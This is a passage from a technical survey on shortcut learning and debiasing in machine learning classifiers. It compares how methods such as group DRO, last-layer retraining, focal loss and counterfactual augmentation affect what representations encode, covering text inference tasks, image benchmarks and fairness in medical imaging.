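- Debiased focal loss multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example gets a weight of 0.01 if p is 90% and 0.49 if p is 30%.
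- Product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and rescales them to add up to one. Where the weak model is already right, the main model can reduce the loss only a little, so it learns mostly from the other examples.
- Confidence regularisation first trains an ordinary model as a teacher. It lowers the teacher's confidence on examples that the weak model finds easy, then trains a new model to reproduce the adjusted predictions.

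Mendelson and Belinkov measured robustness to overlap on the hard cases in a test set called HANS, where the two sentences share words but the second doesn't follow from the first. For example, "The nurse thanked the surgeon" does not imply "The surgeon thanked the nurse".

They measured encoding by compression as well as by the probe's accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't show how much data the probe needed. The idea comes from Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the representations of 1,000 sentence pairs, but only the sender knows which pairs overlap. Sending the answers directly takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits. With a probe, the sender can do better. The sender transmits a few answers directly, and both sides train the same probe on them. An answer to which the probe gives probability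 p then costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and a full bit at 50%. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue with the next batch. The total is the description length, and

compression = bits needed without the probe / bits needed with it.

Compression is high when a probe can learn the attribute accurately from few examples. Mendelson and Belinkov used linear probes and samples in which half the pairs had the shortcut. The table shows some of their results for lexical overlap on MultiNLI.

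| Model | Compression | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy on hard HANS cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| Focal loss, weak model trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Focal loss, both models trained together | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

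The models that handled the hard cases best also encoded overlap most clearly. For 1,000 answers, increasing compression from 3.2 to 4.9 shortens the message from about 310 bits to about 200. Strengthening the debiasing by raising γ from 1 to 4 increased compression further.

Mendelson and Belinkov found the same trends when they split the probing data by label. Without the split, the probe could have inferred overlap from the model's answer, since the two are correlated. On nine grammatical and other linguistic properties, such as tense, the debiased models' average compression was close to that of the ordinary model, so they had not become more informative about language in general. One possible explanation is that a model needs to represent overlap or negation to get the hard cases right.

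Across models, they correlated the gain in compression with the gain in accuracy on hard test cases:

| Shortcut | Dataset | Debiased models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation words | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negation words | MultiNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negation words | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |
| Lexical overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
| Lexical overlap | MultiNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
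| Subsequence | MultiNLI | 8 | 0.626 |

Subsequence is a stricter form of overlap, where the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level, which with seven models requires a correlation above 0.754. The accuracies also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points over five runs for the ordinary model on the hard overlap cases.

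The negative correlation comes from a case where debiasing raised compression without reliably improving accuracy. For negation words on MultiNLI, every debiased model had higher compression (2.60 to 2.85) than the ordinary model (2.42), but their accuracy on the hard test set ranged from 75.6% to 77.8%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary model. For overlap on SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression (4.1 and 4.2) than the ordinary model (4.6), but their accuracy on the hard cases was higher, at 55.7% and 62.0% compared with 48.4%. These results are good evidence that a more robust model can encode a shortcut more clearly, but weak evidence for a steady relation between robustness and compression.

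*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the probing on the same three datasets, again with BERT. Every existing debiasing method it tested made shortcuts easier to extract than ordinary fine-tuning did. The paper's own method, which targets the features directly, made them harder to extract. The increase in extractability is therefore common among these training methods but avoidable, even on these tasks.

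### A new head on an unchanged representation

Retraining only the head gives the most direct evidence that a model can become robust without any change in what it encodes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way, then discarded the heads and fitted new ones by logistic regression on a small held-out sample with equal numbers of examples from every group. The encoder stayed frozen, so the attribute would be exactly as easy to recover with a probe after retraining as before.

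They compared this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Task and attribute | Ordinary training | New head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type, background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Blond hair, gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
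| MultiNLI | Inference, negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Average accuracy fell, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, as we would expect when a classifier stops using a useful shortcut. The new head needs attribute labels only for the held-out sample, while group DRO needs them for all the training data.

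The method works because ordinary training has already produced good features for the real task. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. A network trained on data where 95% of the birds matched their backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal images and 93.7% on those with grey backgrounds. When every training bird matched its background, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on images with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so even a perfect correlation had barely impaired what the network learned about birds.

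A new head cannot always recover the real feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The digit was the shortcut, and it is much easier to learn than the vehicle. A new head could not recover the vehicle well when digit and vehicle matched in every training image, but it could when they matched in 99% of them. *Freeze then Train* (2022) finds that noise also matters. Ordinary training improves the features for a later head when the real features predict the label with less noise than the spurious ones, and harms them when the real features are noisier.

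In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) then asked whether robust training produces better representations than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for an ordinary network and 90.6% for one trained with group DRO. After they gave both networks new heads fitted on balanced data, the ordinary network scored 91.1% and the group DRO network 90.0%. Across six datasets, no robust training method they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had new heads. New heads improved the best group DRO models in only one case, where the held-out data were also more recent. Most of the benefit of group DRO therefore came from a better head.

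They also measured how well a linear classifier could predict the attribute. On Waterbirds, it identified the background from an ordinarily trained network's representation with a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. The classifier learned from balanced data, so it couldn't infer the background from the type of bird. A new head classifies the birds about as accurately, so the same representation supports both a robust bird classifier and an accurate background classifier.

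Waterbirds is an easy case, though, because the large image collections used for pretraining often include these kinds of birds. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy by fitting only a head to a pretrained ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds. ConvNeXt, a larger and newer network, reached 94.0% before training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. On CelebA and the other image datasets they tested this way, training on the task improved the features more clearly.

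### When someone trains the head again

An attribute that the head doesn't use can still matter if another head uses it later. Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested this on CelebA in *BiasFlow*. They froze networks trained by different methods, trained a new head on the original skewed data, and separately trained a linear probe for gender.

They also tried adding a penalty that pulls together the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour:

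penalty = average over labels y of ‖μ(y, man) − μ(y, woman)‖² / d,

where μ is a group's average representation and d the number of dimensions. The table includes one result for Learning from Failure, a method that gives more weight to examples on which a deliberately biased network struggles.

| Training method | Worst-group accuracy, original head | Gender probe's accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, new head on skewed data |
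|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.9% | 93.2% | 40.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 92.5% | 40.7% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 72.2% | 64.1% |
| Learning from Failure with penalty | 61.7% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Group DRO nearly doubled worst-group accuracy, but gender remained about as easy to predict from the representation as after ordinary training. The robustness disappeared when a new head replaced the original one. In the last row, by contrast, the probe did little better than always predicting "woman", which would be right for about 58% of CelebA's training photographs, but worst-group accuracy was 25 points lower than with group DRO alone.

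Hair colour can't explain the high probe scores. Women outnumber men among blond people in CelebA and, narrowly, among everyone else, so the best guess from hair colour alone is always "woman". But Deng and colleagues caution that a probe's accuracy also depends on how well it was trained, and that a new head can fail for reasons other than gender, such as a weaker signal about hair colour.

Training the whole network further had a similar effect. After 30 more rounds of ordinary training on the skewed data, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6%. The penalty barely helped, as accuracy with it still fell from 88.0% to 44.4%. It helped much more for networks that had been given a new head trained on balanced data, which ended at 63.5% with the penalty and 43.7% without it. However, the 63.5% figure varied by 12.7 points between runs.

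The penalty also removed information about other properties that correlate with gender. In the group DRO network, a probe's accuracy at detecting lipstick fell from 88.4% to 67.8%, while its accuracy at detecting narrow eyes hardly changed. Someone who later uses the representation for another task may want some of that information.

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) reports a similar pattern for text, using RoBERTa models that predict people's occupations. The models were debiased, and then their heads were retrained. The bias returned least in the model fine-tuned on text without explicit gender words, which also had the lowest compression for gender. A model trained on oversampled data had the highest compression and, by most measures, the largest bias after retraining, although it had not been the most biased before. The paper calls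 debiasing superficial when it leaves the representation unchanged. Someone who deploys a fixed classifier only needs the original head to behave well, but the behaviour of new heads may matter more to someone who publishes an encoder for others to build on.

### Where robust models encode less of the attribute

Other experiments have found that more robust models have representations that carry less of the bias. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, trained networks on coloured digits and varied how strongly colour correlated with the digit. As the correlation grew, worst-group accuracy fell, and the representation contained more information about colour and less about the digit.

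Their training method first trains an ordinary network on the task. This network relies on the shortcut, so its predictions roughly indicate the attribute. A second network then learns to place examples closer together if they have the same label but different predictions from the first network, and further apart if they have different labels but the same prediction. In the biographies, this would bring female surgeons closer to male surgeons and separate them from female nurses.

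A theorem supports the approach. Define the alignment loss for a label as the average distance between the representations of examples with that label but different attribute values, taking the largest such average if there are several pairs of groups. Then, for each label,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B × C × alignment loss + sampling error,

where B limits the size of the head's weights and C limits how quickly the loss can change with the head's scores. If male and female surgeons have nearly the same vectors, a head with modest weights must give them similar scores. The sampling error shrinks as the groups get larger.

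The method raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 88.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 88.8% on CelebA, without attribute labels for the training data. Zhang and colleagues also tested weaker versions of the method and estimated the mutual information between the representation and the attribute, which is zero when the representation contains no information about the attribute.

| How the second stage chose its comparisons | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: information about background | CelebA: worst-group accuracy | CelebA: information about gender |
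|---|---|---|---|---|
| By label only | 62.3% | 0.484 | 61.5% | 0.322 |
| Examples to separate chosen by label only | 82.2% | 0.160 | 79.2% | 0.238 |
| Examples to separate chosen by prediction only | 86.1% | 0.016 | 75.0% | 0.213 |
| Full method | 88.5% | 0.002 | 88.8% | 0.145 |

On Waterbirds, accuracy rises steadily as information about the background falls. On CelebA, the two middle rows break this pattern. Of these, the version with less information about gender was also less accurate, perhaps because it retained less about hair colour. Even the full method left a good deal of information about gender in the representation.

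### Suppressing spurious directions

Some recent methods act on both the representation and the head. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, calculate two directions from the groups' average representations. The spurious direction runs between groups with the same label and different attribute values, and the core direction between groups with the same attribute value and different labels. In a simplified setting where the minority groups do worst, they derive

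worst-group error = Φ(½ cₛmₛ − ½ cₖmₖ).

Here mₛ and mₖ are the lengths of the spurious and core directions, cₛ and cₖ measure how closely the head's weights align with each, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their training penalty is based on the same two products.

In the formula, mₛ measures how strongly the representation encodes the spurious attribute, and cₛ measures how much the head uses it. If cₖmₖ is 3, mₛ is 2 and cₛ is 0.5, the error is Φ(−1), or about 16%. Halving mₛ lowers the error to about 11%. Rotating the head's weights until cₛ is zero lowers it to about 7%, even though the groups remain as far apart in the representation. Removing the attribute from the representation after that doesn't lower the error further.

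With this penalty, worst-group accuracy reached 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result is 12.6 points above the 78.6% listed for group DRO, but only 0.6 points above the 90.6% that Izmailov and colleagues got from group DRO with early stopping. The penalty had a clearer advantage on coloured digits with one group missing from the training data, where it reached 59.6% and group DRO reached 44.1%. Park and colleagues support their account of the representation mainly with two-dimensional plots and correlations. In the plots, images of birds on different backgrounds overlap, but a probe might still tell the backgrounds apart.

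In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) look for spurious features without attribute labels. They calculate the average representation of each class and treat examples that lie closer to another class's average as the minority. They use the midpoint between the majority and minority averages to estimate where the class would lie in unbiased data. They then learn to rescale each coordinate so that examples move towards that point, and fit a new head to equal numbers of majority and minority examples.

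This works only if the shortcut is strong enough to pull minority examples towards the wrong class. In the mathematical model, with a 90% correlation, the spurious feature has to be at least 1.12 times as large as the real one.

On Waterbirds, they separated the effects of changing the representation and changing the head's training data:

| Representation | Sample for the new head | Worst-group accuracy |
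|---|---|---|
| Original | No new head | 72.6% |
| Rescaled | Ordinary | 87.9% |
| Original | Balanced | 86.9% |
| Rescaled | Balanced | 91.4% |

Either change alone achieved most of the improvement. The head fitted to the rescaled representation also performed well when Li and colleagues gave it the original representation, so it had stopped relying on the background features even when they were present.

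### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict disappears because Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows only that similar representations for different groups are enough to keep the gap in loss small, not that they are necessary. A head that gives the attribute zero weight produces no gap, however far apart the groups' representations are.

The studies also measure different things. If we shrink the gender number from ±1 to ±0.01, a man and a woman with the same duties score are only 0.02 apart, so the alignment loss is tiny and a head with modest weights can hardly use gender. A probe with large weights can still predict gender perfectly. Deng and colleagues saw something like this in real networks. In the group DRO network, their penalty reduced the squared distance between the groups' averages from 0.074 per dimension to almost nothing, but the probe still identified gender correctly 72.2%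 of the time.

Whether a robust model's representation still carries the bias also depends on the attribute and the task. A network can discard the background of a photograph without losing anything it needs to identify the bird, whereas word overlap and negation are part of what a sentence pair means. The task alone can't explain the disagreement, however, because *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* reduced the encoding of these shortcuts on the same natural language inference data where other methods increased it. Those other methods change the training signal for the predictions but don't directly constrain the representation.

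Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that an earlier network got wrong, can improve robustness whether or not the representation holds much information about the bias. On Zhang and colleagues' coloured digits, it improved robustness and kept the information about colour low. On CelebA, Deng and colleagues found that it raised worst-group accuracy from 43.9% to 81.1%, but the gender probe's accuracy was 93.4%, compared with 93.2% after ordinary training.

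The evidence from newer models is uneven. Last-layer retraining has the broadest support. Izmailov and colleagues tested it on dozens of image networks, including vision transformers, and reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA with ConvNeXt. The reference classifier that Darbinyan and colleagues fitted to DINOv2 is another example. Li and colleagues repeated their method on a small vision transformer, where worst-group accuracy rose from 67.1% to 89.1%. The original study that found debiasing makes shortcuts easier to extract and its replication both used BERT. The experiments with Correct-N-Contrast and Park and colleagues' penalty used BERT and older image networks such as ResNet-50.

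## What if the task needs the feature being removed?

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) argues that researchers use "spurious" for two kinds of feature that a model should treat differently. Some are irrelevant to the label, while others are necessary but not sufficient for determining it.

Their example of an irrelevant feature is a director's name in a film review. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is positive whichever director it names. Their example of a necessary feature comes from natural language inference, where researchers call the first sentence of each pair the premise and the second the hypothesis. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which nobody could tell without knowing that the hypothesis contains "not". But the word alone doesn't prove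 a contradiction, since many hypotheses that contain it don't contradict their premises.

### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Two quantities from the literature on causality make this precise. Write Xᵢ for the feature, X₋ᵢ for the rest of the input, and Y(Xᵢ = x) for the label that the example would have if we set the feature to x. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ x) ≠ y | Xᵢ = x, X₋ᵢ, Y = y),

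the chance that an example with both the feature and the label would lose the label if something else that fits replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = x) = y | Xᵢ ≠ x, X₋ᵢ, Y ≠ y),

the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if we put the feature in.

Suppose "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise, and we replace "not" with random words that fit. "Soon", "probably" and "also" all remove the contradiction, while "never" preserves it. If "never" made up a tenth of the replacements, the probability of necessity (PN) would be 0.9. To measure sufficiency, we start from "The differential will soon grow", which doesn't contradict the premise, and change "soon" to "not". That always produces a contradiction, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1 in this context.

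In other contexts, the probability of sufficiency (PS) of "not" for contradiction is 0. If the premise is "The woman was happy", neither "The woman will soon move to Spain" nor "The woman will not move to Spain" contradicts it. Joshi and colleagues therefore average both PS and the probability of necessity (PN) over contexts. On average, "not" has a high PN and a low PS for contradiction, and a director's name has a PN and PS of about zero for sentiment. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They admit that this makes almost every feature of language somewhat spurious, because context can change the effect of nearly any word.

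Lexical overlap is also necessary but not sufficient for one sentence to imply another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". Changing a shared word usually breaks the implication, as in "The teacher paid the doctor". But "The doctor paid the actor" doesn't follow either, even though it reuses the same words.

To estimate PN, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in 20 sampled examples, then labelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for punctuation. These estimates are rough, but the first two are much higher than the third.

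If a task needs a feature, a model is not necessarily wrong to let it affect predictions. *UNMASK* (2026) lists ten spurious features of MultiNLI, and three measures of word overlap had the largest effects on the classifiers' predictions, averaging 11 to 15 percentage points. Such an effect is a mistake only when changing the word overlap would not change the correct label.

### Erasing punctuation and erasing overlap

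To compare overlap with an irrelevant feature, Joshi and colleagues edited MultiNLI so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!". Of these, 90% had the label "neutral", meaning the premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on samples where the feature and the label were independent, then applied INLP. Over successive rounds of projection, they measured how well new linear classifiers could predict the feature and the label. They also reported task accuracy on the minority group. For overlap, this group contains pairs that share most of their words but where the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis.

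Removing the punctuation feature had no significant effect on task accuracy. When the overlap feature was removed, the probe's accuracy fell substantially only after about 300 rounds, and accuracy on the minority group fell with it. Average accuracy fell less. When the negation-word feature was removed, task accuracy stayed much higher than it had with overlap, then dropped suddenly.

Their explanation is that a necessary feature combines with other words into composite features, such as "not good", and that removing the feature destroys those too. The simultaneous fall fits this explanation. But INLP deletes one direction per round for a two-valued attribute, so 300 rounds can remove 300 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions. Some of the loss may therefore come from how much was deleted. Repeating the test with LEACE, which deletes a single direction for such an attribute, would help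 separate the two explanations.

### Balanced labels, unequal accuracy

Balancing the training data breaks the correlation between feature and label without editing the representation. Joshi and colleagues divided MultiNLI pairs into a high-overlap group, where more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise, and a low-overlap group, where less than 20% do. They made all labels equally common within each group, trained on one group and tested on both. They did the same for examples with and without "!!".

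For punctuation, accuracy was similar on both groups. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially where the premise implied the hypothesis, even though overlap did not predict the label in their training data. High-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. Classifying a high-overlap pair may only require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

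Makar and D'Amour's guarantee for balanced data assumed that, among cases with the same label, the evidence for the label has the same distribution for every value of the attribute. Overlap violates that assumption. The experiment is harsher than ordinary balancing, though, because each model saw only one group in training, so a model trained on both groups would probably show a smaller gap.

### Why a robust model may keep the feature

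An artificial task let the researchers control the correlation exactly. Each input was a sequence of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000, and the feature was whether the symbol 2 appeared. In the first version, the label was 1 if the first two symbols matched, so the feature was irrelevant. In the second, the label was the exclusive-or of the match and the feature:

| First two symbols match | 2 appears | Label |
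|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 1 |

Removing the 2 now always flips the label. If all four rows are equally common, the feature is uncorrelated with the label, but a model without the feature can only guess.

They trained small recurrent networks on data with different correlations and, like Mendelson and Belinkov, used compression to measure how easily a probe could extract the feature. In the first version, the feature became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened. In the second, it remained easy to extract at every correlation, including zero.

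They then compared training methods on MultiNLI. The table shows compression:

| Training method | Negation words | Lexical overlap | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.6 | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the data | 2.6 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 2.8 | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 2.9 | 3.9 | 48.5 |
| Group DRO | 2.8 | 4.7 | 14.7 |

After subsampling, transmitting 1,000 answers about punctuation takes 98 bits, up from about 21. The number for overlap hardly changes. A model that distinguishes "good" from "not good" has to represent "not" in some form, and a probe can find it. This would explain why Mendelson and Belinkov's more robust models still encoded negation and overlap.

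An experiment with images gave a similar result for irrelevant features. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, after adding red or blue noise to the pictures. When colour correlated with the label in the training data, a classifier could recover the colour from the model's representation almost perfectly, with a score of 0.996. After training on balanced data, the score was 0.486, about chance.

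But debiasing doesn't always remove a feature, even when the task doesn't need it. After subsampling, a probe still detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy, and debiased focal loss left it slightly easier to extract than before. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, gender stayed easy to predict after group DRO, even though it has no bearing on whether hair is blond.

The task's need for a feature also explains why the feature stays in the representation better than it explains why debiasing can make it easier to extract, as group DRO did for overlap. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* made the same kinds of shortcuts harder to extract on similar data, so the task can't strictly require them to be encoded as strongly as they ordinarily are. Comparing "!!" with overlap also doesn't isolate the effect of the task's need, because "!!" is a fixed string in a fixed place, while overlap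 is a relation between two sentences. The artificial task avoids this problem by using the same symbol in both versions.

### Balancing one word can unbalance another

Gardner and colleagues (2021) proposed treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because context can reverse almost any word's effect. Eisenstein (2022) examined this proposal in *Informativeness and Invariance*, using a toy grammar for reviews such as "The pizza wasn't disappointing". Each review contains a food, a plain or negated verb, and an adjective, and only the verb and adjective determine the sentiment.

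The grammar generates pizza with praise and sushi with criticism with probability (1 + α)/4 each, and the opposite pairings with probability (1 − α)/4 each. If α is 0.8, 90% of pizza reviews are positive, so the food helps predict the label. But we want a model to ignore this correlation, because the label is counterfactually invariant to the food: changing "pizza" to "sushi" would not change any review's sentiment.

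The reverse can also happen. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews with a plain verb ("was delicious") and β₋ the share of negative reviews with a plain verb ("was disappointing"). The rest use negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" for praise. When both shares are one half, neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts sentiment, yet changing either one flips it, so sentiment is again the exclusive-or of the two.

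The verb is uninformative when β₊ = β₋, and the adjective when β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only at one half, so balancing one word generally leaves the other informative. It can even make the other more informative. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, with β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.7, and we balance by discarding as few reviews as possible:

| What we balance | Reviews left | Accuracy from the verb alone | Accuracy from the adjective alone |
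|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 60% | 80% |
| The verb | 160 | 50% | 87.5% |
| The adjective | 80 | 75% | 50% |
| Both | 40 | 50% | 50% |

Balancing the verb strengthens the shortcut through the adjective, and vice versa. Balancing both discards four fifths of the data.

Even when every word is balanced, word pairs can serve as shortcuts. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. A model can memorise these pairs and will then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs too would make an exclusive-or impossible to learn, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a model needs some of these correlations as default assumptions, such as that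 people are happy to receive a gift.

Balancing can still help despite these limits. On the coloured digits, it raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. But when Schrouff and colleagues added a green cross whose position also correlated with the label, and balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy reached just 55.5%. When the noise colour depended on the label as well as the attribute, it was 0%. A penalty for violating separation helped considerably in that last case, but it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance with the green cross.

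Balancing data to remove a shortcut can also reduce performance. *When More is Less* (2023) examined X-ray classifiers that could use the hospital as a shortcut. Adding another dataset reduced performance in 47 cases, and balancing the combined data helped in 45 of them. In 61 cases where the extra data had helped, balancing reduced performance 26 times, probably because it discarded examples.

### When is gender or age relevant?

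Changing "he" to "she" in a surgeon's biography doesn't change the person's profession, so gender is as irrelevant to that label as the director's name is to a review. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend default assumptions, but they think models should not learn social stereotypes of this kind.

The answers to other questions depend on the group. The US military draft, for example, has applied only to men. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on treating groups identically. They built eight new sets of questions, half of which call for different answers for different groups, and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising such differences.

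A model may recognise a difference and still fail to act on it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, prompted ten models to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This prompt gave the best score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The score counts only questions where the difference matters, so a model could also raise it by treating groups differently too often.

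In medicine, an attribute can change how common a disease is or how the disease looks. Suppose a finding is 20 times as likely in people with a disease as in people without it. If 10% of one group and 1% of another have the disease, a person with the finding has a 69% chance of disease in the first group and a 17% chance in the second. A model that can't tell the groups apart will misjudge the risk in both. Age changes how an electrocardiogram should be read, much as "not" changes the meaning of a sentence, so a child's has to be read differently from an adult's.

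Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues conclude in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) that medical models may need to encode demographic attributes. A representation independent of sex would force a classifier to predict breast cancer equally often in men and women. When a model predicts many diseases whose rates differ between groups, even perfectly correct diagnoses partly reveal a patient's group. Requiring independence only within each diagnosis also causes problems. If sick patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, the model has to give patients of different severity the same representation. They add that a model might learn the medically relevant aspects of sex or ethnicity as matters of degree, which could help people who don't fit the usual categories.

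Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence for removal in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 classifiers on one collection of chest X-rays and tested them on five others. On the original data, models that encoded more demographic information generally had larger gaps in error rates between groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a healthy scan. Across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Of the six training methods they used, adversarial removal gave the smallest gaps on average.

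The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Petersen and colleagues object to strict invariance but accept that a mild penalty on encoding the feature may help. Yang and colleagues say that where sex is a cause of disease, as in breast cancer, a model should rely on sex as much as sex actually affects the disease. They also point out that race may affect disease through socioeconomic status, and that this link can vary by place and time. A model that uses a difference in prevalence therefore makes better predictions only as long as that difference lasts.

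A model can use age both as medically relevant information and as a shortcut. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained 125 versions of a classifier for fluid around the lungs, varying how strongly each encoded age. Patients with the condition were on average three years older than those without it. Encoding age less made the models slightly fairer but less accurate. Balancing the ages in the training data instead made them fairer with no loss of accuracy (an AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.882).

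Models that encoded age about equally well differed widely in fairness when their training data differed. Their performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's age after training on balanced data, and by 47% per decade after training on data where sick patients were 11 years older than the others. In the data for a separate skin classifier, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger than the others. The model detected acne less well in older patients, and changing how strongly it encoded age had no consistent effect on that gap. Brown and colleagues recommend separation as the fairness criterion for age, and suggest that independence may suit attributes with no known link to the disease.

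## Do causal methods do better than non-causal ones?

Causal methods, unlike erasure methods such as INLP and LEACE, use an assumption about how the attribute, input and label cause one another. In the biographies, we might assume that changing a surgeon's gender would change the pronouns but not the profession. That assumption, unlike gender labels alone, would justify adding a copy of the biography with the pronouns swapped and the label unchanged.

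The same calculation can count as causal in one paper and non-causal in another. Makar and D'Amour derived the weights in their X-ray study from a causal graph, but *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) classes weighting by label and gender as a statistical method. To find out what causal knowledge contributes, we therefore need to compare causal methods with non-causal ones that use the same data and labels.

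### Adding counterfactual examples

Counterfactual data augmentation adds edited copies of the training examples. One version changes the attribute and keeps the label. If we add a gender-swapped copy of each of the 1,000 biographies, each profession has 500 men and 500 women, and pronouns no longer help predict the profession.

Another version changes both the words that determine the label and the label itself. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) used statistical matching to find words that probably affect the class, replaced them with antonyms and reversed the label. An ordinary classifier lost 10% to 37% of its accuracy on counterfactual examples written by people, and adding the generated examples to its training data raised accuracy by 12% to 25%. This is a gain in robustness, because the human-written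 examples pair the same incidental words with the opposite label.

Both versions assume that the edit changes everything it should and nothing else. Swapping pronouns often changes too little. Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women mention a sport, whatever their profession. Then 56% of surgeons and 24% of nurses in the training data mention one. The swapped copies keep these mentions, so the percentages stay the same after augmentation, and a classifier can still treat sport as a sign of surgery, which favours men.

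Image edits are harder because a model must learn them from the same skewed data. If nearly all the women in the data are nurses, the model may also turn a surgeon into a nurse when it turns a man into a woman. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, measure this problem for data in which hidden common causes link the attributes. Their measure of confounding equals twice the mutual information between two attributes. For gender and profession in the 1,000 biographies it is about 1.06 bits, and for balanced data it is zero. Stronger confounding therefore makes edits harder to learn, although it also makes them more necessary for the classifier.

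Large language models can make freer edits to text. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses one to break a text into short subject-predicate-object statements. It then runs several classifiers and treats the words most of them rely on as genuine evidence, and the words only some rely on as spurious. The language model rewrites the statements containing genuine evidence so that the label changes, keeps those with spurious words, and turns the result back into text.

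The vote can fail when every classifier learns the same shortcut. In the biographies, all of them would probably rely on gender, so CoBA would count gender as genuine evidence. Jin and colleagues avoided this in their gender bias test by supplying a list of gendered words by hand.

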